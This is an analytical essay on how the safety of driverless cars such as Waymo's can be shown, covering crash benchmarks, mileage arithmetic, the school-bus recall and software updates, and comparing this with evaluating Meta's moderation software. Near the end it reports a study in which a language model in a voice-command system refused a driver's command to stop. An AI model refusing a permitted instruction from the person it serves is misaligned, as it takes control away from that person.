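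Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a car passed a bus in Atlanta. It thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

In November, Tanya Topka, who led NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents counted by the school district in Austin, Texas. She asked whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The district then presented a video from 1 December, after the fix, of a Waymo passing a school bus. The bus had been flashing its lights for nearly a full minute, according to the statement in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures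 self-driving cars*. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 cases by late January.

One of these, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

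The matter was still open in late 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that NHTSA has begun a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. A recall query examines whether a remedy worked, and opening one doesn't mean the remedy failed. NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, as also reported in St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Citations may undercount violations, because a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a ticket.

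Waymo did not defend the behaviour as normal driving, though its safety board looked at how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall. The standard was clear and the cars failed to meet it, so the case is relevant to whether anyone can collect enough evidence that a car will follow the rules, but it doesn't support the premise that people disagree about them. Agreement on the rule helped people catch the failure. The buses had cameras on their stop arms, and anyone who watched the footage could see a violation, whereas no footage could settle whether a Facebook post is hateful.

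### The Moral Machine

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has often focused on a much rarer kind of decision. The Moral Machine, the MIT experiment that Grossman mentioned, asked website visitors whom a car should spare when it was bound to kill someone. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the experiment had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Most people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions tended to be more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

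The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Their disagreement was probably still real, but it has little to do with most driving. Collenette and colleagues cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who would rather researchers worked on "safe and anticipatory" driving than on trolley problems. A car that slows down before it reaches the parked lorry will seldom have to choose between two pedestrians. Neither Tesla's recall over rolling stops nor Waymo's over school buses involved choosing a victim.

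Lee recalls a survey question about swerving into a wall to spare a motorcyclist. A milder version of that problem comes up every day, for example when a car passes between a motorcycle and a lorry. Giving the rider more room brings the car's passengers closer to the lorry. People may well disagree about where the car should drive, but they can compare the injuries that result from different positions.

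### Agreeing on the outcome

Two drivers who argue about whether 20 or 40 metres is a safe gap will almost certainly agree that a rear-end collision is bad. So when the rules of driving are vague, an assessor can still count crashes and injuries without first deciding what "considerate" means. Moderation mostly lacks this option. If software removes the caption "someone should shut him up for good", people who disagreed about whether it was a threat will also disagree about whether removing it helped. A post that leads directly to an attack is an exception, but violence is usually hard to trace to a single post.

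This is the main reason to expect certification to be easier for cars, but disputes remain, starting with which collisions to count. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation. The collision was regrettable whoever was at fault, but deciding whether the car was at fault may require a definition of reasonable care. A standard based on RSS would excuse crashes that other people caused, while a simple count would include them all.

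People also object to risks that never turn into crashes. The Austin district wanted the taxis off the road during school runs even though no car had hit anyone in the first months of school-bus violations. By Musk's reasoning, those violations were not a safety issue either, but it would be strange to tell parents to wait for an injury before complaining. When children could be hurt, many people want cars to follow the rule, whatever the crash record shows.

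Delays are even harder to assess. San Francisco's fire department complained in 2023 that driverless taxis kept getting in the way of its crews. That August it said two cars operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had delayed an ambulance carrying a patient who later died. Cruise replied that its video showed the ambulance had room to pass. No crash statistic would include this incident, and the two sides disagreed about whether the cars had caused any harm.

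Emergency crews could record how long cars hold up their ambulances, and regulators could set a limit. But somebody would have to weigh minutes of delay against the risk of a collision, and the law requires drivers to give way when it is safe without specifying how to weigh the two. Waymo had tried to prevent one kind of delay by programming its cars not to hold up buses, and that is why they drove past the stop arms.

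## How has the safety of driverless cars been shown?

A regulator can count crashes even without a definition of considerate driving. The old objection was that no developer could drive far enough for the count to mean much. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* quantified this objection for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous has a chance of F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ of causing or being involved in a death in any given mile, so its chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

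n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(0.05) / F = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's test fleet, later Waymo's, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because even a very safe fleet will eventually be involved in a death. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how many miles it would take to estimate a fleet's rate fairly precisely, and to show that a slightly safer fleet really was safer:

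| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

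In the last row, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and would need other methods as well.

Tests need far fewer miles when they measure common events or large improvements. Injuries, for example, are about 70 times as frequent as deaths. If a fleet halved the death rate instead of cutting it by 20%, the formula for the last row would give about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock were also considering tests before cars went on sale, whereas a commercial service with 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks.

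### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates and percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
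|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between 3 serious crashes and 58, even though 3 is a small number. A fleet that has three such crashes could reasonably have expected between about one and nine, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, if 58 is the right number for human drivers.

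Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404. The difference was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 for Waymo and 169 for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that a type of crash that falls by a larger percentage than the total becomes a smaller share of it. Rear-end crashes fell by a smaller percentage, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth of the human total.

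In most of those rear-end crashes, the other driver seems to have hit the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Apart from some crashes in which the Waymo had stopped in a bad place, only four of the 78 had mixed or unclear fault. The article relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which may favour its cars. A car that stops suddenly for no good reason can also cause a rear-end crash that police blame on the driver behind.

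### How to build a human benchmark

The estimate that human drivers would have had 58 serious crashes depends on the benchmark. Nobody records how often people crash on exactly the streets that Waymo uses, so researchers start with police reports and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, and then make several adjustments.

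Crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of one fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer human crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, they moved into busier areas, where the human crash rate was over 30% higher than the average. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

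In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's record includes every one of its cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the fleet look far worse than it is.

Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while many human drivers don't report theirs to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo divides the number of human injury crashes in police reports by 0.68. With this correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 82% lower than the human rate. Without it, the difference would be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for serious crashes or airbag crashes, which people are more likely to report. If some of these also go unreported, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison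 understates Waymo's advantage.

These adjustments leave out some differences. The mileage data don't show the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Many human drivers also have older cars with fewer safety features. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the gap. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the study compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Insurance claims also don't depend on anyone calling the police.

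Critics could still object that Waymo or its partners had done much of this work. The journalist Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, rejected the enthusiasm of "wide-eyed boosters and enthralled journalists". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* took the opposite view, but quoted an interviewee who conceded that the analysis would be more credible from someone other than Waymo. He said the data were public but "no one else has picked up the baton".

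### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026 an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). IIHS is an American research body funded by insurers. The study examined the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024.

The researchers removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. They first reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash, such as a parking barrier touching the roof, which left 736. For each of these, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company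 name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymos with no human driver.

Those Waymos had driven about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
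|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin result tells us very little because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. That count is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been almost 50% below the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

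A more serious concern is that the result depends on the researchers' judgement. The sample contained 372 incidents involving Waymos without a human driver, and the researchers judged 308 of these too minor to report. If all 372 had counted, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers had misjudged about 139 of those 308 incidents, which seems unlikely, especially since they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Across all companies, the reports mentioned the police in 68% of the incidents coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and only 16% of those coded "no".

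Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymos had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Part of this difference comes from empty cars rather than better driving, because 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

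The study's results for cyclists are less reassuring. Waymos were involved in three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, although the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's later data are much stronger evidence, and they show fewer injury crashes involving cyclists than the benchmark for human drivers, with nine against 65.

A comparison of the IIHS figures with Waymo's shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. For injury crashes in San Francisco, per million miles, they are:

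| | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Waymo | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Difference | 90% fewer | 76% fewer |

The rate for human drivers in Waymo's analysis is more than five times the rate in the IIHS study. Correcting for unreported injuries would multiply a rate by only about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from location, since the IIHS study covered a wider area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the busy parts of San Francisco where its cars drive. The two analyses also cover different years.

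Using the figure least favourable to Waymo from each source, its overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still about 55% lower than the IIHS study's overall human rate of 1.49. Critics can reasonably dispute whether the true reduction is 55% or 82%, but it would take a much larger error to eliminate it.

The IIHS study isn't fully independent, because its mileage came from Waymo and the companies wrote the crash descriptions. Only Waymo published enough mileage for the comparison, so the results don't apply to its competitors. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

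### Why deaths are still uncertain

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the 275 million figure assumes no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and the rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark includes such deaths, so a fair test has to count them for Waymo too.

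Each death increases the distance a fleet must drive to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. The fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

The 1.09 figure is also a poor match for Waymo's service because it covers the whole country, including freeways, and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers on city streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had about six in 271 million miles. Waymo could then pass the test with one fatal crash, but not quite with two, which would require about 286 million miles.

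Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. Its three crashes in the category "serious injury or worse" include any fatal ones for which it could obtain a police report. A comparison with human drivers' death rate could therefore depend on how many of the three were fatal, and one more fatal crash could reverse the result. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths.

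Comparing driverless cars with unimpaired drivers, a stricter benchmark, would require even more miles of driving. The safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. To show with 95% confidence that it matches them, a fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death.

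The large fall in serious injuries makes a similar fall in deaths likely, because both have many of the same causes, such as drivers who drink, text or speed out of impatience. A driverless car has no such driver, but it could have a rare fault that causes few injuries and several deaths, such as failing to recognise a stationary lorry at high speed.

Small numbers can also produce alarming results. A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, though it found fewer injury crashes overall. The newsletter Changing Lanes replied that one incident made up a third of the statistical case. A rate based on three crashes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third of the New York drivers' rate to more than four times that rate. Professional drivers are a reasonable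 comparison for a taxi company, but these numbers are too small to show whether Waymo is safer than they are.

### What a safety case adds

A company has no driverless miles before its first release, so it has to rely on other evidence. *Driving to Safety* suggested simulation, mathematical analysis and tests of particular situations. A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument.

The argument starts with a broad claim, for example that the car poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of central Phoenix. A hazard analysis then lists ways in which the claim could be false. One might be that a child runs out from behind a parked van. The developer decides how well the car must cope with this hazard and collects evidence that it does:

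1. On a test track, engineers measure how soon the sensors detect a child-sized dummy.
2. In simulation, they vary the child's speed, the light and the width of the gap thousands of times.
3. On public roads with a safety driver, they check whether the car slows down near parked vans, and whether real children move as the simulated ones did.

An assessor looks for gaps, such as a test that used only dry roads. The third kind of evidence matters because a simulation can repeat its designers' mistakes. If they assume children always run in a straight line, a million simulated miles won't show what the car does when a child turns back.

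Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, since software that obeys the speed limit and can't be drunk was unlikely to start many of those crashes. However, the 82% still depends on how the simulated drivers would have reacted.

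Road experience then adds to the confidence a developer had before release. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that including this earlier confidence is more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's approach, which considers only a car's miles. But it adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

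Suppose a new car's death rate is either one-fifth of the human rate or twice the human rate. After studying the safety case, one assessor is 90% confident that the car is the safer kind, while another thinks the chances are even. The fleet then drives 100 million miles without a death. The chance of this is about 80% if the car is the safer kind and about 11% if it is the dangerous kind. By Bayes' rule, the first assessor should now be about 98% confident and the second about 88%. The second would need roughly 210 million miles without a death to become as confident as the first is after 100 million.

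A good safety case can replace a great deal of driving, but only if the developer's early confidence in it is justified. Developers can be wrong about that, as Waymo was when its cars kept passing school buses. Waymo says its published crash figures aren't meant to decide whether the cars are "safe enough". It decides that before each release, using its safety case, and later checks the decision against the crash record.

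### What an average can hide

Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for more than 25 years. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (Koopman, 2023), he describes himself as the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. He thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will take years to know how the totals turn out at scale. But his main objection would stand even if the figures were right.

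Engineers say that a car has a positive risk balance if it is safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen argue that an acceptably safe car must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and that its makers must follow industry standards and address concentrations of risk and concerns about fairness.

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year. If driverless cars replaced them and killed 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrians would be worse off, and many of them never chose to ride in a driverless car. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) says that a credible target should consider who bears the risk.

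Waymo's figures mostly address this concern for the groups they cover. Compared with the human benchmark, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The figures don't show whether children or disabled pedestrians benefited equally, a question Koopman (2024) also raises. There were only seven pedestrian injury crashes, too few to compare by age or disability.

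Koopman would judge negligence by asking whether the car owed someone a duty of care and whether a human driver who did the same thing would have been negligent. More miles of driving won't answer those questions, and he calls statistical arguments "irrelevant" to them. A driver who runs a red light and hits someone can't avoid liability by pointing to thirty years of safe driving.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human could have. The speed limit was 25 mph, but the crash happened during the morning drop-off, about 40 feet from a 15 mph zone, and Understanding AI asks whether the car should have been more cautious. In Waymo's comparison, this is one injury crash in 271 million miles, whatever the answer.

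Some incidents don't appear in the comparison. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just after the entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison omits this crash because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, and because its benchmark excludes freeways.

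Waymo has a good reason to count only crashes in which its car made contact. Police data don't list vehicles that nobody touched, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. But the rule favours a fleet whose typical mistake is stopping in the wrong place. If driverless cars cause more collisions between other people than human drivers do, without being touched themselves, the comparison will miss it. Such crashes seem to be rare. They made up only two of the 78 that Understanding AI reviewed, so they are unlikely to cancel out hundreds of avoided injuries.

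Koopman predicts in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that the public will judge robotaxis by individual rides and crashes rather than by totals. He may well be right about the public, but the title goes too far, because about 840 fewer injury crashes matter a great deal to the people who would have been in them. His criteria are more useful as additions to the crash record. An assessor could compare rates for each vulnerable group, review the worst incidents one by one, and refuse a certificate to a car that failed either check, even if it passed the overall test.

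### Proof after release

Waymo's crash record is now strong enough to show that, for injury crashes on the streets where its cars drive, the fleet did less harm than average human drivers. Over 271 million miles, the cars met rare situations about as often as those situations occur on those streets, including ones that no engineer had listed. A set of tests can therefore supply enough evidence even though nobody can list every rare case in advance, contrary to the argument in four steps.

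This evidence would have been impossible to collect before release, as Kalra and Paddock said. The first people to share the road with the cars had to rely on the developer's safety case, and people in a city with a new operator still do. Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts almost everything important from its crash reports. It also found that the Chinese government publishes no crash data, although the Chinese service Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026.

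Regulators could limit that early risk by letting a fleet grow in stages. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes, with rules that change as evidence arrives. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 11 injury crashes in 3 million miles, and a new fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about two. That difference would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that the new fleet was safer than human drivers on those streets. A regulator could require this evidence before allowing a larger fleet, then keep monitoring deaths, because assessing the risk of death would take hundreds of millions of miles.

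But such a test couldn't tell the parents in Santa Monica whether 17 mph was too fast outside a school.

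## Does the evidence hold when the world, the rules or the software change?

Waymo built its crash record on particular streets, under particular traffic laws, with software it has since replaced many times. The record is a good guide to next year only if these things stay much the same, or change in ways that don't affect safety. Meta's accuracy figures have the same limitation, and conditions change much more on a social network.

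### Rare cases in large numbers

People who compare the two fields often start with the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Suppose a car meets a loose horse once in ten million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 830 years. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026. If each covers 100 miles a day, roughly the average for Waymo's cars in late 2025, the fleet drives about 450,000 miles a day and meets a loose horse about every 22 days.

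Suppose that one post in ten million is equally rare in kind. Even at 200 billion posts a quarter, a low estimate for Facebook and Instagram together, Meta receives about 2.2 billion posts a day, including about 220 of the rare kind. Waymo's present fleet would need more than 13 years to encounter 220 loose horses.

So a large platform usually has examples of a rare case, but it may struggle to find them. If its software recognised all 220 posts but also wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 others, it would flag about 220,000 harmless posts a day, or a thousand for each correct flag.

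A robotaxi company has far fewer examples to learn from. In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars should have met the loose horse about 27 times, but they have probably never met most of the situations that each occur once in a billion miles. If there are 100 such situations, the fleet has probably met about 24. At its present size, it would meet one of the 100 about every 22 days, and about three-quarters of the time that situation would be new to the fleet.

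A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still keep revealing new faults. These faults don't make the crash rate wrong, but it is a poor guide if surprises become more frequent or more dangerous, or if the car gets worse at handling them.

### Changes in the surroundings

Most streets change slowly, and a taxi company can avoid some hazards by narrowing its operating domain. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. Waymo had no full remedy yet, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All 3,791 affected vehicles had these interim changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA.

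A company can keep its cars away from a hazard only if it knows the hazard is there. Forecasters can warn of heavy rain across a city, but a road crew can close a lane in a few minutes, and the company may not know about it when its cars arrive. Topcu and colleagues wrote that the environments of autonomous systems can't be confined within clear boundaries and may change abruptly. For robotaxis, that was too pessimistic about snow and unmapped cities, which companies can avoid, but it was right about roadworks.

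It also describes a global social network well. Meta can't close Facebook when a war starts. The share of Facebook views that showed violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.20% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to "real world events".

A change in the share of posts that break a rule can change a measured error rate even if the software treats every post as before. Suppose the software removes 80% of violating posts and 0.02% of all others. If 0.15% of posts break the rule, about 86% of its removals are correct. If 0.20% do, the figure rises to 89%. Anyone comparing the two figures might think the software had improved.

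Meta can let its software decide alone on spam but not threats, on English posts but not Amharic ones, or on copies of known images but not new ones. In late 2025 Meta credited "more targeted deployment of automated systems" with helping to reduce its mistakes. But it is also extending automation. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites the Financial Times for Meta's goal of automating at least 90% of review requests for some types of violation by the end of 2026.

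Limits can apply to accounts as well as content. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his reach before Brazil's October 2026 election. Meta then told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

These limits create a problem for content moderation that taxi companies mostly avoid. Keeping a car in the depot prevents it from hitting anyone, but a threat that software isn't allowed to judge stays online until a person reads it.

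### People who try to get past the software

Scammers notice when their posts disappear, and they try new versions until one gets through. They can then reuse that version as often as they like, so a weakness that ordinary users would hit once in ten million posts could appear in a million posts by the end of the week. Floods, by contrast, don't become more common because self-driving cars handle them badly.

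Meta (2026) reported under the EU's code on disinformation that it took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The people making fake accounts had probably become more active, because Meta also estimated that these accounts rose from about 4% to 5% of daily users. Better detection could also have contributed to the increase in accounts acted against.

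A test on last month's posts shows how well the software did against people who had not yet adapted to it. An assessor could hire people to try to evade the software, but would have to do so regularly, and any certificate would need an early expiry date.

Defences against abuse can also block legitimate users. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had reacted to intense bursts of automated reading by "a Claude tool". Software trained on data from ordinary days could easily mistake either pattern for an attack.

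Most road users have no reason to defeat a driverless car. Vandals can throw paint at its sensors, but they have to be nearby and can't quickly try many variations. Pedestrians might start stepping out in front of the cars if they learn that the cars always stop, which would make past crash rates a less reliable guide to future ones. Waymo's record with pedestrians shows no sign of this so far.

### When the rules change

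In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and lifted some restrictions on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. A post that reviewers had correctly labelled a violation in December could be allowed a month later. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%. The fall doesn't show how many old labels the new rules made wrong, because Meta also acted on fewer posts before users reported them.

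Smaller changes have the same effect. In late 2020 Meta clarified how its nudity policy applied to certain kinds of image. It then restored some posts it had removed and had to revise its published figures for the previous quarter, as its *Corrections and adjustments* explains.

Suppose an assessor has 10,000 labelled posts, and the software matches 95% of the labels. The company then changes a policy, which reverses the correct label for 3% of the posts. If the software stays the same, its score could fall to 92%, if it matched all the old labels on those posts, or rise to 98%, if it matched none of them. Only 300 labels need correcting, but people may have to reread thousands of posts to find them.

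A language model that reads the policy can switch to a new version the same afternoon, so the company doesn't have to retrain it. But the assessor still needs new labels to check whether the model applies the new version correctly.

Traffic law changes too, though usually with public notice, and a new speed limit comes with new signs. More importantly, changing the law doesn't change what counts as a crash. If a city lowers a limit from 30 mph to 20, evidence that a car obeyed the old limit becomes much less useful, but the count of people it injured remains correct. That count may be a conservative estimate of future injuries, since slower cars tend to injure fewer people.

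### When the software changes

Software updates are a bigger problem for the evidence about cars. The school-bus recall covered software versions that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 until just before 5 November, according to the CarComplaints article *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Miles driven before 20 August could not have revealed a fault that came with the update.

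Waymo said its next software version handled school buses better than human drivers, but Austin's school district counted five more incidents that November, after the announced updates (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Each software version could drive far enough to show a difference in injuries, but not nearly far enough to show one in deaths. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 22 million miles in the 11 weeks between those releases. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 83 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have had about 15. A crash record for each version would also have missed the school-bus fault, because none of the cars involved hit anyone.

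After a software update, an assessor could compromise by counting each old mile as a fraction of a new one. If the assessor judged a fifth to be right, 250 million old miles would count as 50 million. Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would give a company a reason to delay safety fixes, but counting old miles in full would overstate the evidence, because an update can introduce new faults.

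The discount is hard to choose because it depends on an engineering judgement about what the update could affect, and engineers can get this wrong, as Waymo's did with the August update. Topcu and colleagues say that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and should ideally adapt as that context changes, in a way everyone concerned can follow.

Platforms can update their evidence for new software with less work than carmakers can. Before releasing a new version, Meta could run it on a million old posts and have people examine only those on which the old and new versions disagreed. This works because the posts are the same whichever version processes them. A carmaker can replay old sensor recordings too, but if the new software brakes earlier, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted. So moderation evidence tends to hold up better after a change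 of software than after a change of rules, and the reverse tends to be true of crash evidence.

Companies that buy a language model from a supplier have less control over updates. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models in an experimental system that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the car. One model refused a command to stop, and some took many seconds to respond. The paper notes that carmakers have little say in how such models are trained and tested. If the supplier replaced the model, a carmaker might have to repeat its tests without knowing what had changed.

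### One flaw in every copy

Suppose 4,000 human drivers each meet the same confusing row of traffic cones, and each has a 1% chance of driving into the closed lane. The number who do so will average 40 and almost certainly fall between 20 and 60. Now suppose 4,000 cars run identical software, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it sends them all into the lane. The average is still 40, but the actual number will be either 0 or 4,000.

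A thousand cars with the same software don't provide a thousand independent tests, because their errors are correlated. If they all pass a row of cones safely, the assessor has learned something about that row but not much about the next one. Real fleets are less uniform than this example, since cars approach from different angles and in different traffic.

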